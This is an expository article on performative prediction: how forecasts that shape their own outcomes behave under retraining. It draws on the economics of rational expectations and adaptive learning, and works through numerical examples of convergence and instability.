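# Convergence and instability when AI predictors are trained on outcomes their own outputs shaped

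## Predictions that change the outcomes they are scored on

Performativity is the causal influence of a prediction on the outcome it predicts. Election polls, credit scores, traffic estimates and video recommendations have this influence because people act on them, whereas forecasting a comet's path does not change it. Economists and sociologists have worried about the effect for about a century. It became a practical concern in computing when companies began making such predictions with systems that learn from past outcomes, because the systems' own earlier predictions had partly caused those outcomes.

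### One loop in one equation

Take a video platform. A model predicts how long a visitor will spend on each video. The platform puts the videos with high predictions in prominent places, visitors spend longer on what they find there, and the platform fits its next model to the watch time it has recorded. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses this example, and the assumption behind it fits on one line:

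outcome = m + b × prediction + noise

Here m is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the prediction. For a video it is something like quality, and Hardt calls it the stable signal. The feedback coefficient b is how much the outcome changes when the prediction rises by one unit. Noise is everything else, and it averages to zero. Suppose m is 30 seconds and b is 0.5. Visitors would then watch the video for 30 seconds on average even if the platform predicted zero watch time and ranked it low, and each extra second of predicted watch time would add half a second of real watch time through better placement. Hardt lets both m and b vary between videos. The linear model is still a simplification that leaves out curves, jumps and any effect of earlier predictions.

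The feedback is self-reinforcing when b is positive, as on the video platform, and self-defeating when b is negative. For example, when a navigation service announces that a road is clear, drivers take it and the road fills. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) traces the difference to two types of people, "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Trackers cause bank runs by withdrawing their money because they expect others to, while hermits stay home because they expect everyone else to be on the road.

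Suppose the outcome is the number of cars per minute on the road, with m = 90 and b = −0.5. If the service forecasts an empty road, 90 cars a minute arrive. If it forecasts 90, only 45 do. A forecast between 0 and 90 will come true, and we can find it by setting the prediction p equal to the average outcome, p = m + b × p, which gives p = m/(1 − b) = 90/1.5 = 60. A forecast of 60 keeps 30 of the 90 cars away, so 60 arrive. This self-consistent prediction is called a fixed point.

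The video with m = 30 and b = 0.5 also has its fixed point at 60, as does anything with m = 60 and no feedback. All three produce the same record, a prediction of 60 and outcomes that average 60, so nobody can infer the size of b, or even its sign, from a system already at its fixed point. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows more generally that a predictor that is shaping the data can look, from the data, like one that is merely very good.

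Training adjusts a model until its predictions fit a set of recorded examples as closely as possible. The loss is the number that measures the misfit, such as the squared difference between predicted and actual watch time. In retraining, the operator trains a new model on data gathered since the last one went live, deploys it, and repeats the cycle. With squared error as the loss, the best single prediction is the average outcome, so a round of retraining replaces the prediction p with m + b × p. This function is the retraining map T, which takes the current model to the model that best fits the data the current model produces. Economists call it the T-map. A fixed point is a prediction that T leaves unchanged.

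### Existence, learning and merit

The system may fail to find a self-consistent prediction even when one exists, and finding one does not guarantee a good outcome.

With the straight-line response, a fixed point exists unless b is exactly 1 and m is not zero, in which case the average outcome is always m above the prediction. A jump in the response can also remove the fixed point. Perdomo constructs an event whose probability is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it when the forecast is higher, so no single forecast can be correct. A forecaster can still be right on average by picking at random between 50% and a number slightly above it, though that would be an odd way to issue a public forecast like a weather forecast.

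Whether retraining reaches the self-consistent forecast of 60 depends on how strongly drivers react and on how the forecaster learns. If the first forecast is 90 and each retraining uses only the latest outcomes, the forecasts run 90, 45, 67.5, 56.25, 61.9, each half as far from 60 as the last and on the other side of it. If drivers react more strongly, with m = 150 and b = −1.5, the fixed point is still 60, but a forecast of 70 leads to 45, then 82.5, then about 26, and the swings keep growing. Even in this case, a forecaster who averages over all past days would settle down, under a condition that economists call E-stability.

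If accuracy is all that counts and the noise is the same whatever the prediction, the fixed point is the best prediction, because any other adds a systematic error to the same noise. This does not hold in general. In Perdomo's example, the forecaster near 50% is calibrated, meaning that the event happens about as often as the forecasts state, but the average squared error is about 0.25, roughly the worst any forecast could do in that example. If the forecaster announced 0% instead, the event would happen 1% of the time and the error would be 0.01. The announced number would be slightly wrong, but the forecasts would be far more accurate because the announcement would have made the events easier to predict.

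*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes two ways a predictor can lower its error: learning, which fits the world as it currently is, and steering, which changes the world so that the predictions fit it better. People who praise a forecast usually have only learning in mind. Machine-learning researchers therefore call a model performatively stable if it is best on the data it induces, and performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss once its effect on the data is also counted. Accuracy may also be the wrong measure. If a road jams at 50 cars a minute, a correct forecast of 60 still leaves drivers stuck in traffic.

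### From Morgenstern to rational expectations

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later one of the founders of game theory, raised the problem in his habilitation thesis of 1928. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, his contemporaries were eager to apply the new statistics to the business cycle. Morgenstern thought this hopeless, because any forecast published with authority would set off economic activity that altered the outcome. In one of his illustrations, Moriarty is trying to catch Sherlock Holmes, who can take the train to Dover or get off at an earlier station. If a forecaster publishes the prediction "Dover", Moriarty goes there, so Holmes gets off early. If the forecaster publishes "the earlier station", Moriarty goes there instead and Holmes travels on to Dover. As in Perdomo's example, the response jumps from one place to another with nothing in between, so whichever prediction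 is published turns out to be wrong.

Twenty years later the sociologist Robert Merton named the self-reinforcing case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He describes an imaginary bank in 1932 that is solvent until a false rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money, which makes it insolvent. Anyone who had spread the rumour could then point to the outcome as proof, a result Merton calls a "reign of error". A footnote covers the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy". Confidence in the bank would also have been self-confirming, since Merton stipulates that it would have survived for years without the rumour. The straight line cannot illustrate two self-confirming outcomes like these, but a curved response can have several fixed points, and which one people end up at may depend on where they started.

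Merton's main subject was racial prejudice in America, and one of his cases closely resembles a modern training loop. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that Black workers broke strikes. Shut out of union jobs, many of those workers had little choice but to take work from employers whose staff were on strike, and the unionists took this as confirmation. A change of policy exposed the loop. In industries that admitted Black workers, Merton reports, their strikebreaking virtually disappeared. More observations under the old policy would only have strengthened the mistaken belief.

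Formal replies to Morgenstern came in 1954 from Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who wrote about prices, and from Herbert Simon, who wrote about polls that draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. They asked whether a forecaster can publish a prediction and still be right. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which do not affect the outcome, from public ones, which may. The one-dimensional version of the argument can be shown on a graph of the outcome against the prediction, with both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The two are equal along the diagonal. When the prediction is 0, the outcome cannot be below 0, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. When the prediction is 1, the outcome cannot be above 1, so the curve ends on or below the diagonal. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast published at that point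 comes true.

The proof that a fixed point exists requires a continuous response and outcomes with lower and upper bounds. It doesn't cover the case b = 1, where outcomes are unbounded and the response line can run parallel to the diagonal forever. Watch time is limited by the length of the video, so a continuous response must meet the diagonal somewhere. The only fixed point may be where everybody watches to the end, which is perhaps not an outcome anybody would have chosen.

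The 1954 papers' answer to Morgenstern is correct but rather limited because, as Perdomo notes, they proved that a correct public prediction exists without showing how to find it. According to Palacio-Vera, the forecaster would have to know the whole response function, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and so may never learn the right number even though there is one. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a richer model of a whole exchange economy under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

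Economists mostly turned from public forecasts to the expectations of everyone in the market. In *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, Muth (1961) proposed that firms' expectations are "essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory". He considered a market for a crop that nobody can store. Farmers decide how much to plant based on the price they expect, and the actual price then depends on how much they planted. A high expected price leads to a large harvest and a low actual price, so the feedback is self-defeating. In the notation used here, b is minus the ratio of two slopes, the response of supply to the expected price over the response of demand to the actual price. If we reuse the numbers from the road example as prices, with m = 90 and b = −0.5, farmers who all expect 60 plant an amount that sells, on average, for 60.

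A rational expectations equilibrium is a fixed point at which forecasts equal the true average of the outcomes they help to produce, given what people know at the time. Muth argued that if economic theory predicted prices much better than firms did, an insider could profit from the difference by speculating, running a firm or selling forecasts, and that such opportunities disappear only when firms' expectations match the theory on average. He did not claim that farmers solve equations or that they all agree. His argument also implied that a public prediction of the kind Grunberg and Modigliani had in mind would have no substantial effect unless it rested on inside information.

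The argument doesn't explain how forecasters reach the equilibrium. Evans and McGough (2020), in *Adaptive Learning in Macroeconomics*, stress that rational expectations are an equilibrium, and that it is generally not rational for an individual to hold them unless everyone else does. Suppose last season's price was 80 and all farmers but one expect 80 again. They plant accordingly, and the average price comes out at 90 − 40 = 50. The remaining farmer should forecast 50, because the equilibrium forecast of 60 would be wrong, as would the others' forecast of 80. To get it right, that farmer has to know m, b and what the others expect.

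DeCanio (1979), in *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience*, complained that the literature was "strangely vague" about how anyone could achieve the rationality it assumed. Muth had offered no method besides computing the forecast from complete knowledge of the market. Competition alone does not guarantee rational forecasts, because it weeds out poor forecasters only if good forecasts are worth more than they cost to make. Such complaints led to models of adaptive learning, in which people forecast by fitting a regression to past data and updating it as new data arrive. Economists can then prove or disprove that these people reach the equilibrium.

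Little of this reached computer science. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that, until recently, machine learning theory treated the process that generates the data as fixed, whatever the model predicted. Juan Perdomo and three colleagues dropped that assumption in 2020 and gave the field its name, performative prediction. The machine-learning loop differs from Muth's in several ways. A platform makes a separate prediction for each person or video, whereas a macroeconomic forecast concerns one aggregate. Deployment can change who or what appears in the data as well as how they behave. The model also usually comes from a restricted family that could not fit the outcomes perfectly even if they did not respond to its predictions, which is one reason a stable model need not be the best one available. Finally, there is no need to speculate about how a platform forms its expectations, because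 it retrains on a schedule with an algorithm that its engineers can write down.

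## When least-squares learners reach rational expectations

Muth's farmers get the equilibrium price if they all expect it. In the 1980s economists worked out whether farmers who start with a different expectation would learn to expect that price. The adaptive learners in this theory fit their regressions to past prices by least squares, choosing the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. Evans and McGough justify this method with a "Cognitive Consistency Principle", under which the people in an economic model should be about as smart as economists, who usually run a regression when they need a forecast.

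### From what farmers believe to what happens

Suppose buyers want 200 − 2 × price tonnes of a crop. Farmers have to plant before they know the price, and they plant enough to supply 20 + expected price tonnes. The price settles where the two quantities match, at 200 − 2 × price = 20 + expected price. Solving for the price, and adding noise for the weather and for changes in demand, gives

price = 90 − 0.5 × expected price + noise

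so m = 90 and b = −0.5, which is minus the slope of supply (1) over the slope of demand (2).

Farmers usually know something else that matters, such as the cost of fertiliser at planting time. Let w be that cost, measured as a deviation from its average. Suppose that one extra unit of w would raise the crop's price by d = 3 if forecasts stayed the same, because farmers would grow less. The market equation becomes

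price = m + b × prediction + d × w + noise

The farmers don't know this equation. They believe that price = a + c × w + noise, and they estimate a and c from the record. Economists call this belief the perceived law of motion. Anyone who holds it predicts a + c × w, and substituting that prediction into the market equation gives

price = (m + b × a) + (d + b × c) × w + noise

which is the actual law of motion. It has the same form as the farmers' belief, usually with different coefficients. The T-map takes the believed coefficients to the actual ones:

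T(a, c) = (m + b × a, d + b × c)

Without fertiliser in the model, a is the prediction and T is the retraining map of the road example, but adding fertiliser makes T act on a whole forecasting model. The fixed point is a = m/(1 − b) = 60 and c = d/(1 − b) = 2. The equilibrium coefficient on fertiliser is lower than the direct effect of 3 because farmers who see expensive fertiliser expect a high crop price, and so cut their planting less than they otherwise would.

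### Averaging the past

If we drop fertiliser again, the least-squares forecast for each season is the mean of all past prices. Suppose the farmers first guess 90 and there is no noise. The price is then 90 − 45 = 45. That is the only past price, so their next forecast is also 45, and the price is 67.5. The mean of 45 and 67.5 is 56.25, which leads to a price of about 61.9 and a next forecast of about 58.1. The table compares these forecasts with those from the road example, which used only the latest outcome, and repeats the comparison for stronger feedback (m = 150, b = −1.5).

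| Season | b = −0.5, latest price only | b = −0.5, mean of all prices | b = −1.5, latest price only | b = −1.5, mean of all prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 67.5 | 56.3 | 82.5 | 63.8 |
| 4 | 56.3 | 58.1 | 26.3 | 60.6 |
| 5 | 61.9 | 58.8 | 110.6 | 60.2 |

Even with b = −1.5, the mean takes farmers almost to the fixed point of 60 by the fifth season. To see why, write the mean as a running update. After t prices,

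new forecast = old forecast + (1/t) × (latest price − old forecast)

The weight 1/t is the gain g. On average the latest price is T(old forecast), so each update moves the forecast a fraction 1/t of the way towards that value. Ignoring noise, each round multiplies the gap between the forecast and the fixed point by 1 − (1 − b)/t. With b = −1.5, this factor is −1.5 in the first round, −0.25 in the second and about 0.17 in the third. From then on it stays between 0 and 1, so the forecast stops jumping from one side of the fixed point to the other. The same happens for any negative b once t exceeds 1 − b.

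When b is above 1, the factor is 1 + (b − 1)/t, which is more than 1 in every round, so the gap keeps growing. QuantEcon's lecture *Least Squares Learning in Self-Referential Models* simulates the case m = 1 and b = 1.4, whose fixed point is −2.5. Without noise, a learner who starts at 0 moves to 1, then 1.7, then 2.26. Averaging more data doesn't help, because each new observation pulls the average further from the fixed point.

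The same threshold applies in the noisy case. If learners weight all past data equally, their estimates converge to the rational expectations equilibrium with probability 1 when b is below 1, and with probability 0 when b is above 1. Margaret Bray and Nathan Savin proved the result for b below 1 from first principles in 1986. Marcet and Sargent (1989), in *Convergence of Least Squares Learning Mechanisms in Self-Referential Linear Stochastic Models*, gave a general method for proving both results. They also dropped Bray and Savin's assumption that inputs such as fertiliser costs are independent from one season to the next, which real costs rarely are.

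Least-squares learning therefore always converges in a cobweb market with ordinary supply and demand, however strongly farmers respond to expected prices. It also converges under self-reinforcing feedback as long as the feedback is less than one for one, which some economic models guarantee. In one that Evans and McGough describe, firms produce θ extra units for each unit by which the price level exceeds what they expected, while the money supply limits total spending. A higher expected price level makes firms produce less, and the same spending on fewer goods raises prices. The feedback coefficient is θ/(1 + θ), which lies between 0 and 1 for any positive θ.

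Marcet and Sargent treat share prices in a similar way. Today's price is today's dividend plus a fraction λ of the price investors expect next period, and a fraction ρ of any change in the dividend carries over to the next period. Investors estimate how strongly the price depends on the last dividend, and b is λ × ρ. In QuantEcon's simulation, λ is 0.8 and ρ is 0.9, so b is 0.72 and the estimates settle around 3.2, compared with 0.9 if investors ignored the future. Most of the price's response to dividends in this example therefore comes from expectations of future prices, which themselves depend on expectations, and investors still learn the response correctly.

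Farmers could also try to reach the equilibrium by reasoning alone. Evans and McGough call this the eductive approach, and it assumes that everyone knows the market equation, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. With m = 90 and b = −0.5, nobody can expect a negative price, so the price can't exceed 90. Everyone can work that out, so the price can't fall below 45. The same reasoning then lowers the ceiling to 67.5 and raises the floor to 56.25, and the range closes in on 60. With m = 150 and b = −1.5, the reasoning gives a ceiling of 150 but no useful floor, so the range stops narrowing. Each step applies T in full, so the argument works only if b is between −1 and 1. When b = −1.5, farmers do better by averaging their records, which requires no knowledge of the market.

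### Why a differential equation predicts a noisy learner

Marcet and Sargent took their method from the control engineer Lennart Ljung, who had published it in 1977 for machines that estimate the behaviour of the systems they control. Statisticians call this family of methods stochastic approximation. It replaces the noisy updates with a smooth equation that has no noise at all:

dφ/dτ = T(φ) − φ

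Here φ stands for all the coefficients of the forecasting model, and τ is rescaled time. In the equation, the coefficients move steadily towards the values that fit the outcomes they are currently producing.

When a learner has 1,000 prices on record, the gains over the next 1,000 seasons (1/1001, 1/1002 and so on) add up to about 0.69, which is the total weight on the systematic pull towards T(φ). The noise partly cancels from season to season, so if it has a standard deviation of 10 in each season, its combined effect has a standard deviation of only about 0.22. As the record grows from one million prices to two million, the gains again add up to about 0.69, but the standard deviation of the combined noise is only about 0.007. Each doubling of the record therefore brings the same amount of pull with less noise, and the path looks more and more like a solution of the differential equation.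 The clock τ is the sum of the gains so far, which grows roughly like the logarithm of t.

A fixed point is E-stable if solutions of this equation that start near it return to it. With one coefficient, the equation is dp/dτ = m − (1 − b) × p, where p is the prediction. The distance from the fixed point is proportional to e^(−(1 − b)τ), so it shrinks exactly when b is below 1. If b is 0, predictions don't affect outcomes, and the result reduces to the standard guarantee that least squares finds the right coefficients given enough data.

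The argument also rules out learners settling on a wrong model. Near any φ that is not a fixed point, T(φ) − φ keeps moving the estimates in the same direction, and because the gains sum to infinity, the estimates eventually move away from φ. Marcet and Sargent prove that the estimates converge to such a point with probability zero. Learners may never settle, but if they do, and their regression includes every variable that matters, they have rational expectations.

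These learners are still not rational while they are learning. They fit their regressions as if the market's coefficients were constant, but their own changing forecasts move those coefficients. Marcet and Sargent call this a "continually falsified assumption". The error fades as the estimates converge, because the coefficients settle when the forecasts do. A learner who noticed the drift earlier might discount old data, which leads to a constant gain and changes the stability conditions.

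### Several coefficients at once

When a forecasting model has several coefficients, the derivative of T is a matrix. Each entry gives the effect of one believed coefficient on one actual coefficient. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which T multiplies a small error in the direction of the corresponding eigenvector. The fixed point is E-stable if every eigenvalue has a real part below 1.

Predictions that each pass the test on their own can still be unstable together. Suppose a platform often recommends two videos together, and an extra second of predicted watch time for either adds 0.5 seconds to its own watch time and 0.8 seconds to the other's. Each video would pass on its own, with b = 0.5. But if both predictions are 10 seconds too high, both outcomes rise by 5 + 8 = 13 seconds, and retraining on all past data moves both predictions further off. The eigenvalue for this shared error is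 1.3. If one prediction is 10 seconds too high and the other 10 seconds too low, each outcome moves 3 seconds in the opposite direction to its prediction's error, and the eigenvalue is −0.3. The platform would therefore learn the difference between the two watch times correctly, but its estimate of their average would be badly wrong.

Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, in which case mistakes rotate from one coefficient to another as they grow or shrink. With small steps, only the real part determines whether the path spirals inwards. Learners who take full steps, replacing their old model with T(old model), converge only if every eigenvalue is less than 1 in absolute value. Stephen DeCanio studied full steps in 1979. Marcet and Sargent point out that whenever full steps converge, the differential equation is also stable, but the reverse fails for eigenvalues below −1, as in the b =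 −1.5 market in the table.

The condition also applies to models that are too complicated to work out by hand. In Marcet and Sargent's hardest example, firms decide how much to invest by forecasting the whole industry's capital from its past value and the rental cost of capital. Their investment then determines the industry's capital, so one of the regression's inputs depends on past forecasts. With QuantEcon's parameter values, the eigenvalues of T's derivative are about −0.28 and −0.36, well within the stable range.

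### Forecasters who leave something out

Marcet and Sargent's theorem assumes that the learners' regression includes every variable that matters, which is a lot to ask. Suppose the crop price depends on wages as well as fertiliser:

price = m + b × prediction + d₁ × w₁ + d₂ × w₂ + noise

where w₁ is the cost of fertiliser and w₂ is the wage, both measured from their averages. The farmers record only fertiliser, so they predict a + c × w₁. The actual law of motion now contains a wage term that their model has no room for, and T as defined so far doesn't return a model of the kind they use.

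Evans and McGough deal with this by adding a step that finds the best fit to the actual law using only a constant and w₁. Let k be the average rise in wages that goes with a one-unit rise in fertiliser cost. The projected T-map sends a to m + b × a as before, and sends c to d₁ + k × d₂ + b × c. Its fixed point, with c = (d₁ + k × d₂)/(1 − b), is a restricted perceptions equilibrium. Forecasters there use the best model that includes only a constant and w₁, given the prices their own forecasts help to produce. The condition for learning this equilibrium is again that b is below 1.

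Let both direct effects be 3, k be 0.5 and b be −0.5. Farmers who track both costs would learn a coefficient of 2 on each. Farmers who track only fertiliser learn a coefficient of 4.5/1.5 = 3, because fertiliser partly stands in for wages. Their errors average zero and are uncorrelated with fertiliser cost, so no check they could run on their own data would reveal a problem. But when wages rise by one unit and fertiliser doesn't, the price rises by 3. If farmers had tracked wages, it would have risen by only 2, because they would have foreseen the higher price and planted more. Under self-defeating feedback, leaving out a variable therefore makes outcomes more volatile as well as harder to predict. With b = 0.5, leaving out wages instead reduces the price response to the same wage rise from 6 to 3.

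The projected T-map is the closest economic counterpart to retraining a machine-learning model from a restricted family. If the loss is squared error, a restricted perceptions equilibrium meets the definition of a performatively stable model. This correspondence follows from comparing the two definitions and is not a published theorem. The learners' model can also have the wrong functional form. Evans and McGough report that when supply and demand are curved and farmers fit a straight line, learners reach the single restricted perceptions equilibrium, at least if supply shocks stay small.

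### A unique equilibrium that people cannot learn

Nobody chooses b in a crop market. In monetary policy the central bank partly does, because its interest-rate rule determines what happens after people change their forecasts. The standard New Keynesian model, which economists use to study such rules, has two equations:

output gap = expected output gap − s × (interest rate − expected inflation) + shock

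inflation = β × expected inflation + λ × output gap + shock

The output gap is how far output lies above its normal level, and the expectations are for the next period. The parameter s measures how strongly spending reacts to interest rates, and β is a discount factor just below 1. A Taylor rule completes the model by setting the interest rate at h × inflation + k × output gap, where k is now the bank's response to output.

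Suppose people come to expect inflation to be one percentage point higher. If the bank raises its rate by less than that, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms, so spending and inflation rise. If the bank raises its rate by more, spending falls, which works against the mistaken forecast. The dictionary entry *Learning in Macroeconomics*, by Evans and Honkapohja, gives the exact condition for E-stability under a rule that reacts to current data as λ × (h − 1) + (1 − β) × k > 0. With no response to output, h has to exceed 1, which economists call the Taylor principle. With illustrative values of β = 0.99, λ = 0.3, s = 1 and k = 0, the largest real part among the eigenvalues is 1.71 if the bank holds its rate fixed, 1.16 if h is 0.8, and 0.79 if h is 1.5. Stability requires a value below 1, so only the last rule is stable, even though people learn the same way in all three cases.

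Macroeconomists had mostly judged such rules by determinacy, meaning that the model has exactly one rational expectations equilibrium that doesn't explode. Bullard and Mitra (2002), in *Learning about monetary policy rules*, also asked whether people could learn that equilibrium. For rules that use current data, the inequality above guarantees both determinacy and learnability. But central banks receive output and inflation figures late, and a rule that reacts to last period's data can have one property without the other. Evans and McGough recount that if h is below 1 and k lies in an intermediate range, the equilibrium is unique but learners don't converge to it.

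The two tests can disagree because determinacy only counts how many paths stay bounded when everybody already has rational expectations. It doesn't cover what happens when people's forecasts are slightly wrong. To get both properties from a lagged-data rule, the bank has to set h above 1 and keep k small, because the solutions explode if it responds too strongly to output. Bullard and Mitra found that a rule that responds strongly to inflation and only slightly to anything else passes both tests robustly.

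Two interest-rate rules can support the same equilibrium but differ in whether people can learn it. Evans and Honkapohja describe rules that are optimal if everybody has rational expectations but make learning unstable if they don't. These rules usually set the rate according to the underlying shocks alone. They recommend rules that respond directly to the public's forecasts. Such rules restore stability, even while the central bank is still estimating how the economy works.

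The disagreement had practical consequences after the financial crisis, when US interest rates had been near zero for years. Some economists proposed raising the rate at once to the level consistent with the inflation target and holding it there, arguing that inflation would then have to rise to match. That follows under rational expectations, but Evans and McGough argue that under learning the policy could cause a new recession. People don't raise their inflation forecasts just because the rate has gone up, so borrowing becomes more expensive in real terms, spending and inflation fall, and then the forecasts fall too.

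How often a unique equilibrium fails to be learnable depends on what the learners can observe. McCallum's *Determinacy, Learnability, and Plausibility in Monetary Policy Analysis* shows that in a very broad class of linear models, a unique equilibrium is always learnable if people know the current values of the variables they are forecasting. Bullard and Mitra's case is therefore an exception that depends on a delay in the data. The Taylor principle itself seems fairly robust. Preston's *Learning about Monetary Policy Rules when Long-Horizon Expectations Matter* found that it still ensures convergence when households and firms forecast many periods ahead.

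### Where the E-stability principle runs out

In the linear market, the theorem that learning converges when b is below 1 holds from any starting point. Most E-stability results are local, meaning they describe only what happens near the fixed point. If T is nonlinear, and especially if it has several fixed points, an unlucky run of early data can move the estimates so far that the differential equation leads them somewhere else. Early data can have this effect because the gain is still large.

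To get convergence with probability 1 in such cases, theorists usually add a projection facility. They draw a boundary around the equilibrium, and whenever an update would take the estimates across it, the learner discards the update and restarts from a point inside. Marcet and Sargent interpret this as people ignoring observations that clash with their prior beliefs. The boundary is easy to justify in their investment example, because a firm that believed capital was growing too fast would face a planning problem with no solution. In other models the device is harder to defend, because the learner has to know roughly where the equilibrium is before learning it.

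The projection facility can't make estimates converge to an unstable fixed point unless the boundary excludes every other belief. But it can hide another failure, in which the estimates keep running into the boundary and never settle. This may happen if the differential equation points outwards at some part of the boundary. Theorists who don't use the facility get weaker results, such as convergence with some positive probability.

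E-stability depends on the forecasting model as well as the fixed point. Evans and McGough note that learners who include superfluous terms, such as extra past values, can face stricter stability conditions than learners who use the simplest adequate model, even though the extra coefficients are zero in equilibrium. This is because errors in those coefficients can also grow during learning.

The learning algorithm can matter as well. Least squares moves the coefficients in the direction that reduces the latest error, and rescales each move according to how much the inputs vary and how closely they move together. Near a fixed point this rescaling cancels the inputs' variation, so the simple equation dφ/dτ = T(φ) − φ is enough. Stochastic gradient learning skips the rescaling, so its equation is dφ/dτ = M(φ) × (T(φ) − φ), where M(φ) is the matrix of the inputs' average squares and products.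 With one input, M is a positive number and changes only the speed, but with several inputs it can also change the direction of the path.

Heinemann (2000), in *Convergence of Adaptive Learning and Expectational Stability*, built a counterexample from this difference. The outcome in the model depends on people's forecasts of today's value and of tomorrow's:

outcome = m + b₁ × forecast for today + b₂ × forecast for tomorrow + shock

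The model has two kinds of rational expectations equilibrium. In the first, plain kind, the outcome is a constant plus the current shock. In the second, it also depends on its own past value and possibly on the past shock. When people forecast from a constant and the last outcome, gradient learning and least squares have the same stability conditions. Heinemann then let them use the last shock as a third input. In the plain equilibrium, the last outcome is just a constant plus the last shock, so the two inputs carry the same information. A learner who puts a weight of 0.7 on the outcome and −0.7 on the shock, and adjusts the constant, makes the same forecasts as one who ignores both. Their forecast errors are therefore the same too, and gradient learning does not push these weights back to zero.

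Heinemann simulated 50,000 runs for each of two settings. With b₁ = −0.25 and b₂ = −1.5, only the plain equilibrium is E-stable, but 402 of the 2,713 runs that converged went to other equilibria. With b₁ = 1.25 and b₂ = −1, the plain equilibrium is not E-stable, yet 2,896 of the 4,335 runs that converged went to forecasting models equivalent to it. Heinemann used no projection facility, and divergence was common. The simulations show that gradient learners can reach equilibria that are not E-stable, but the proportions depend on the grid of starting values, so they don't measure how often this would happen in an economy. Heinemann's analysis also shows that a gradient learner may be unable to reach an equilibrium that is E-stable.

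For least squares, the E-stability principle still appeared to hold here, although the calculation tended to break down as the two inputs became indistinguishable. Heinemann notes that gradient rules are common in training neural networks. An operator who refits a linear model on all stored data in each round is doing least squares, so the theorem applies unchanged. One who adjusts the model slightly after each new example is closer to Heinemann's gradient learner and has to check the inputs as well as the feedback.

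## How the amount of past data kept changes stability

The theorem that least squares converges whenever b is below 1 assumes that learners keep every past outcome and weight them equally. An operator may have good reasons to discard old data: viewers' tastes change, storage costs money, and a model fits faster on a month of data than on ten years of it. But discarding it can make a convergent loop diverge, even if the people and their responses stay the same.

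### One multiplier

With a general gain g in place of 1/t, the running update for the mean becomes

new forecast = old forecast + g × (latest outcome − old forecast)

If the old forecast is one unit too high, the outcome it produces is on average b units too high. The new forecast gives weight 1 − g to the old forecast and weight g to the outcome, so without noise the gap between the forecast and the fixed point changes to

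new gap = (1 − g + g × b) × old gap = (1 − g(1 − b)) × old gap

The gap shrinks to zero if this multiplier stays between −1 and 1. The table applies this rule to three ways of treating old data. A batch is the data collected between one retraining and the next.

| Data used | Gain | Multiplier | Converges if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest batch only | 1 | b | b is between −1 and 1 |
| All batches, older ones discounted | constant g | 1 − g(1 − b) | b is below 1 and g is below 2/(1 − b) |
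| All batches, equally weighted | 1/t | 1 − (1 − b)/t | b is below 1 |

If drivers on a road react very strongly to the forecast, with m = 240 and b = −3, the fixed point is 240/4 = 60 cars a minute. If the service starts with a forecast of 61 and retrains on the newest batch alone, its next forecasts are 57, 69, 33 and 141, and each error is three times as large as the last. Traffic cannot be negative, so the forecasts end up alternating between 0, which brings 240 cars a minute, and 240, which brings none.

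With g = 0.25, the multiplier is zero. The outcome of 57 is 4 below the forecast of 61, so the first update lowers the forecast by a quarter of that gap, to 60. With g = 0.6, the multiplier is −1.4, and the forecasts run 61, 58.6, 62.0, 57.3, 63.8, moving further from 60 each time. At the dividing line, g = 0.5, the forecasts alternate between 61 and 59 forever. Equal weighting starts with a gain of 1, so its first forecasts also swing, to 57, 63 and 59. The fourth update has a gain of 1/4 and brings the forecast to 60.

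A small gain helps here because the fixed point always lies between the old forecast and the latest outcome. A learner that moves only part of the way toward that outcome can therefore stop near the fixed point.

Economists have used both versions. Evans and McGough trace an iterative form of expectational stability, which applies T in full at every step, to a 1985 paper by George Evans. The definition based on small steps followed in 1989. Machine-learning engineers make the same choice between refitting a model and adjusting the old one. With a single prediction and squared error, one step of gradient descent moves the prediction a fixed fraction of the way towards the newest outcomes, so the learning rate, which sets the step size, also sets g.

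If the model has several coefficients, every eigenvalue of T's derivative has to pass the test, and complex eigenvalues have more trouble passing. A real eigenvalue of 0.5 allows any gain up to 1. A pair at 0.5 ± 2i has the same real part, so it is also E-stable, but a constant gain has to stay below about 0.24 or the mistakes will grow.

### When b is above 1

When b is above 1, equal weighting fails, and so does any other set of positive weights. If the first forecast is one unit above the fixed point, the first outcome is b units above it. Each later forecast averages outcomes that are all at least b units too high, so it is also at least b units too high, and the outcome it produces is higher still. Only a negative gain would work, which would mean lowering the forecast whenever the outcome came in above it.

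Averaging slows the divergence considerably. With b = 1.4, ten rounds of retraining on the newest batch multiply the gap by 29, while a thousand rounds of retraining on all batches multiply it by only 18. The slower divergence may not be an advantage, because an operator would notice the fast one within weeks but could easily mistake the slow one for a gradual change in what people like.

### How fast averaging works

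For large t the logarithm of the equal-weighting multiplier is close to −(1 − b)/t. The gains of 1/t add up to about the logarithm of t, so the gap shrinks roughly as

t^(−(1 − b))

The record therefore has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/(1 − b)) to halve the gap. This factor is 2 with no feedback and 1.19 with b = −3, so self-defeating feedback speeds up averaging once the early swings are over. The factor rises to 4 with b = 0.5, about 1,000 with b = 0.9, and about a million with b = 0.95.

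With b = 0.95, a learner that starts with no data needs about a million observations to halve its initial error. Multiplying out the exact factors gives 560,000 if the first outcome replaces the initial guess, and 1.6 million if the guess counts as one observation. The error shrinks this slowly because each outcome repeats 95% of the forecast's error, and the average keeps the outcomes that earlier, worse forecasts produced.

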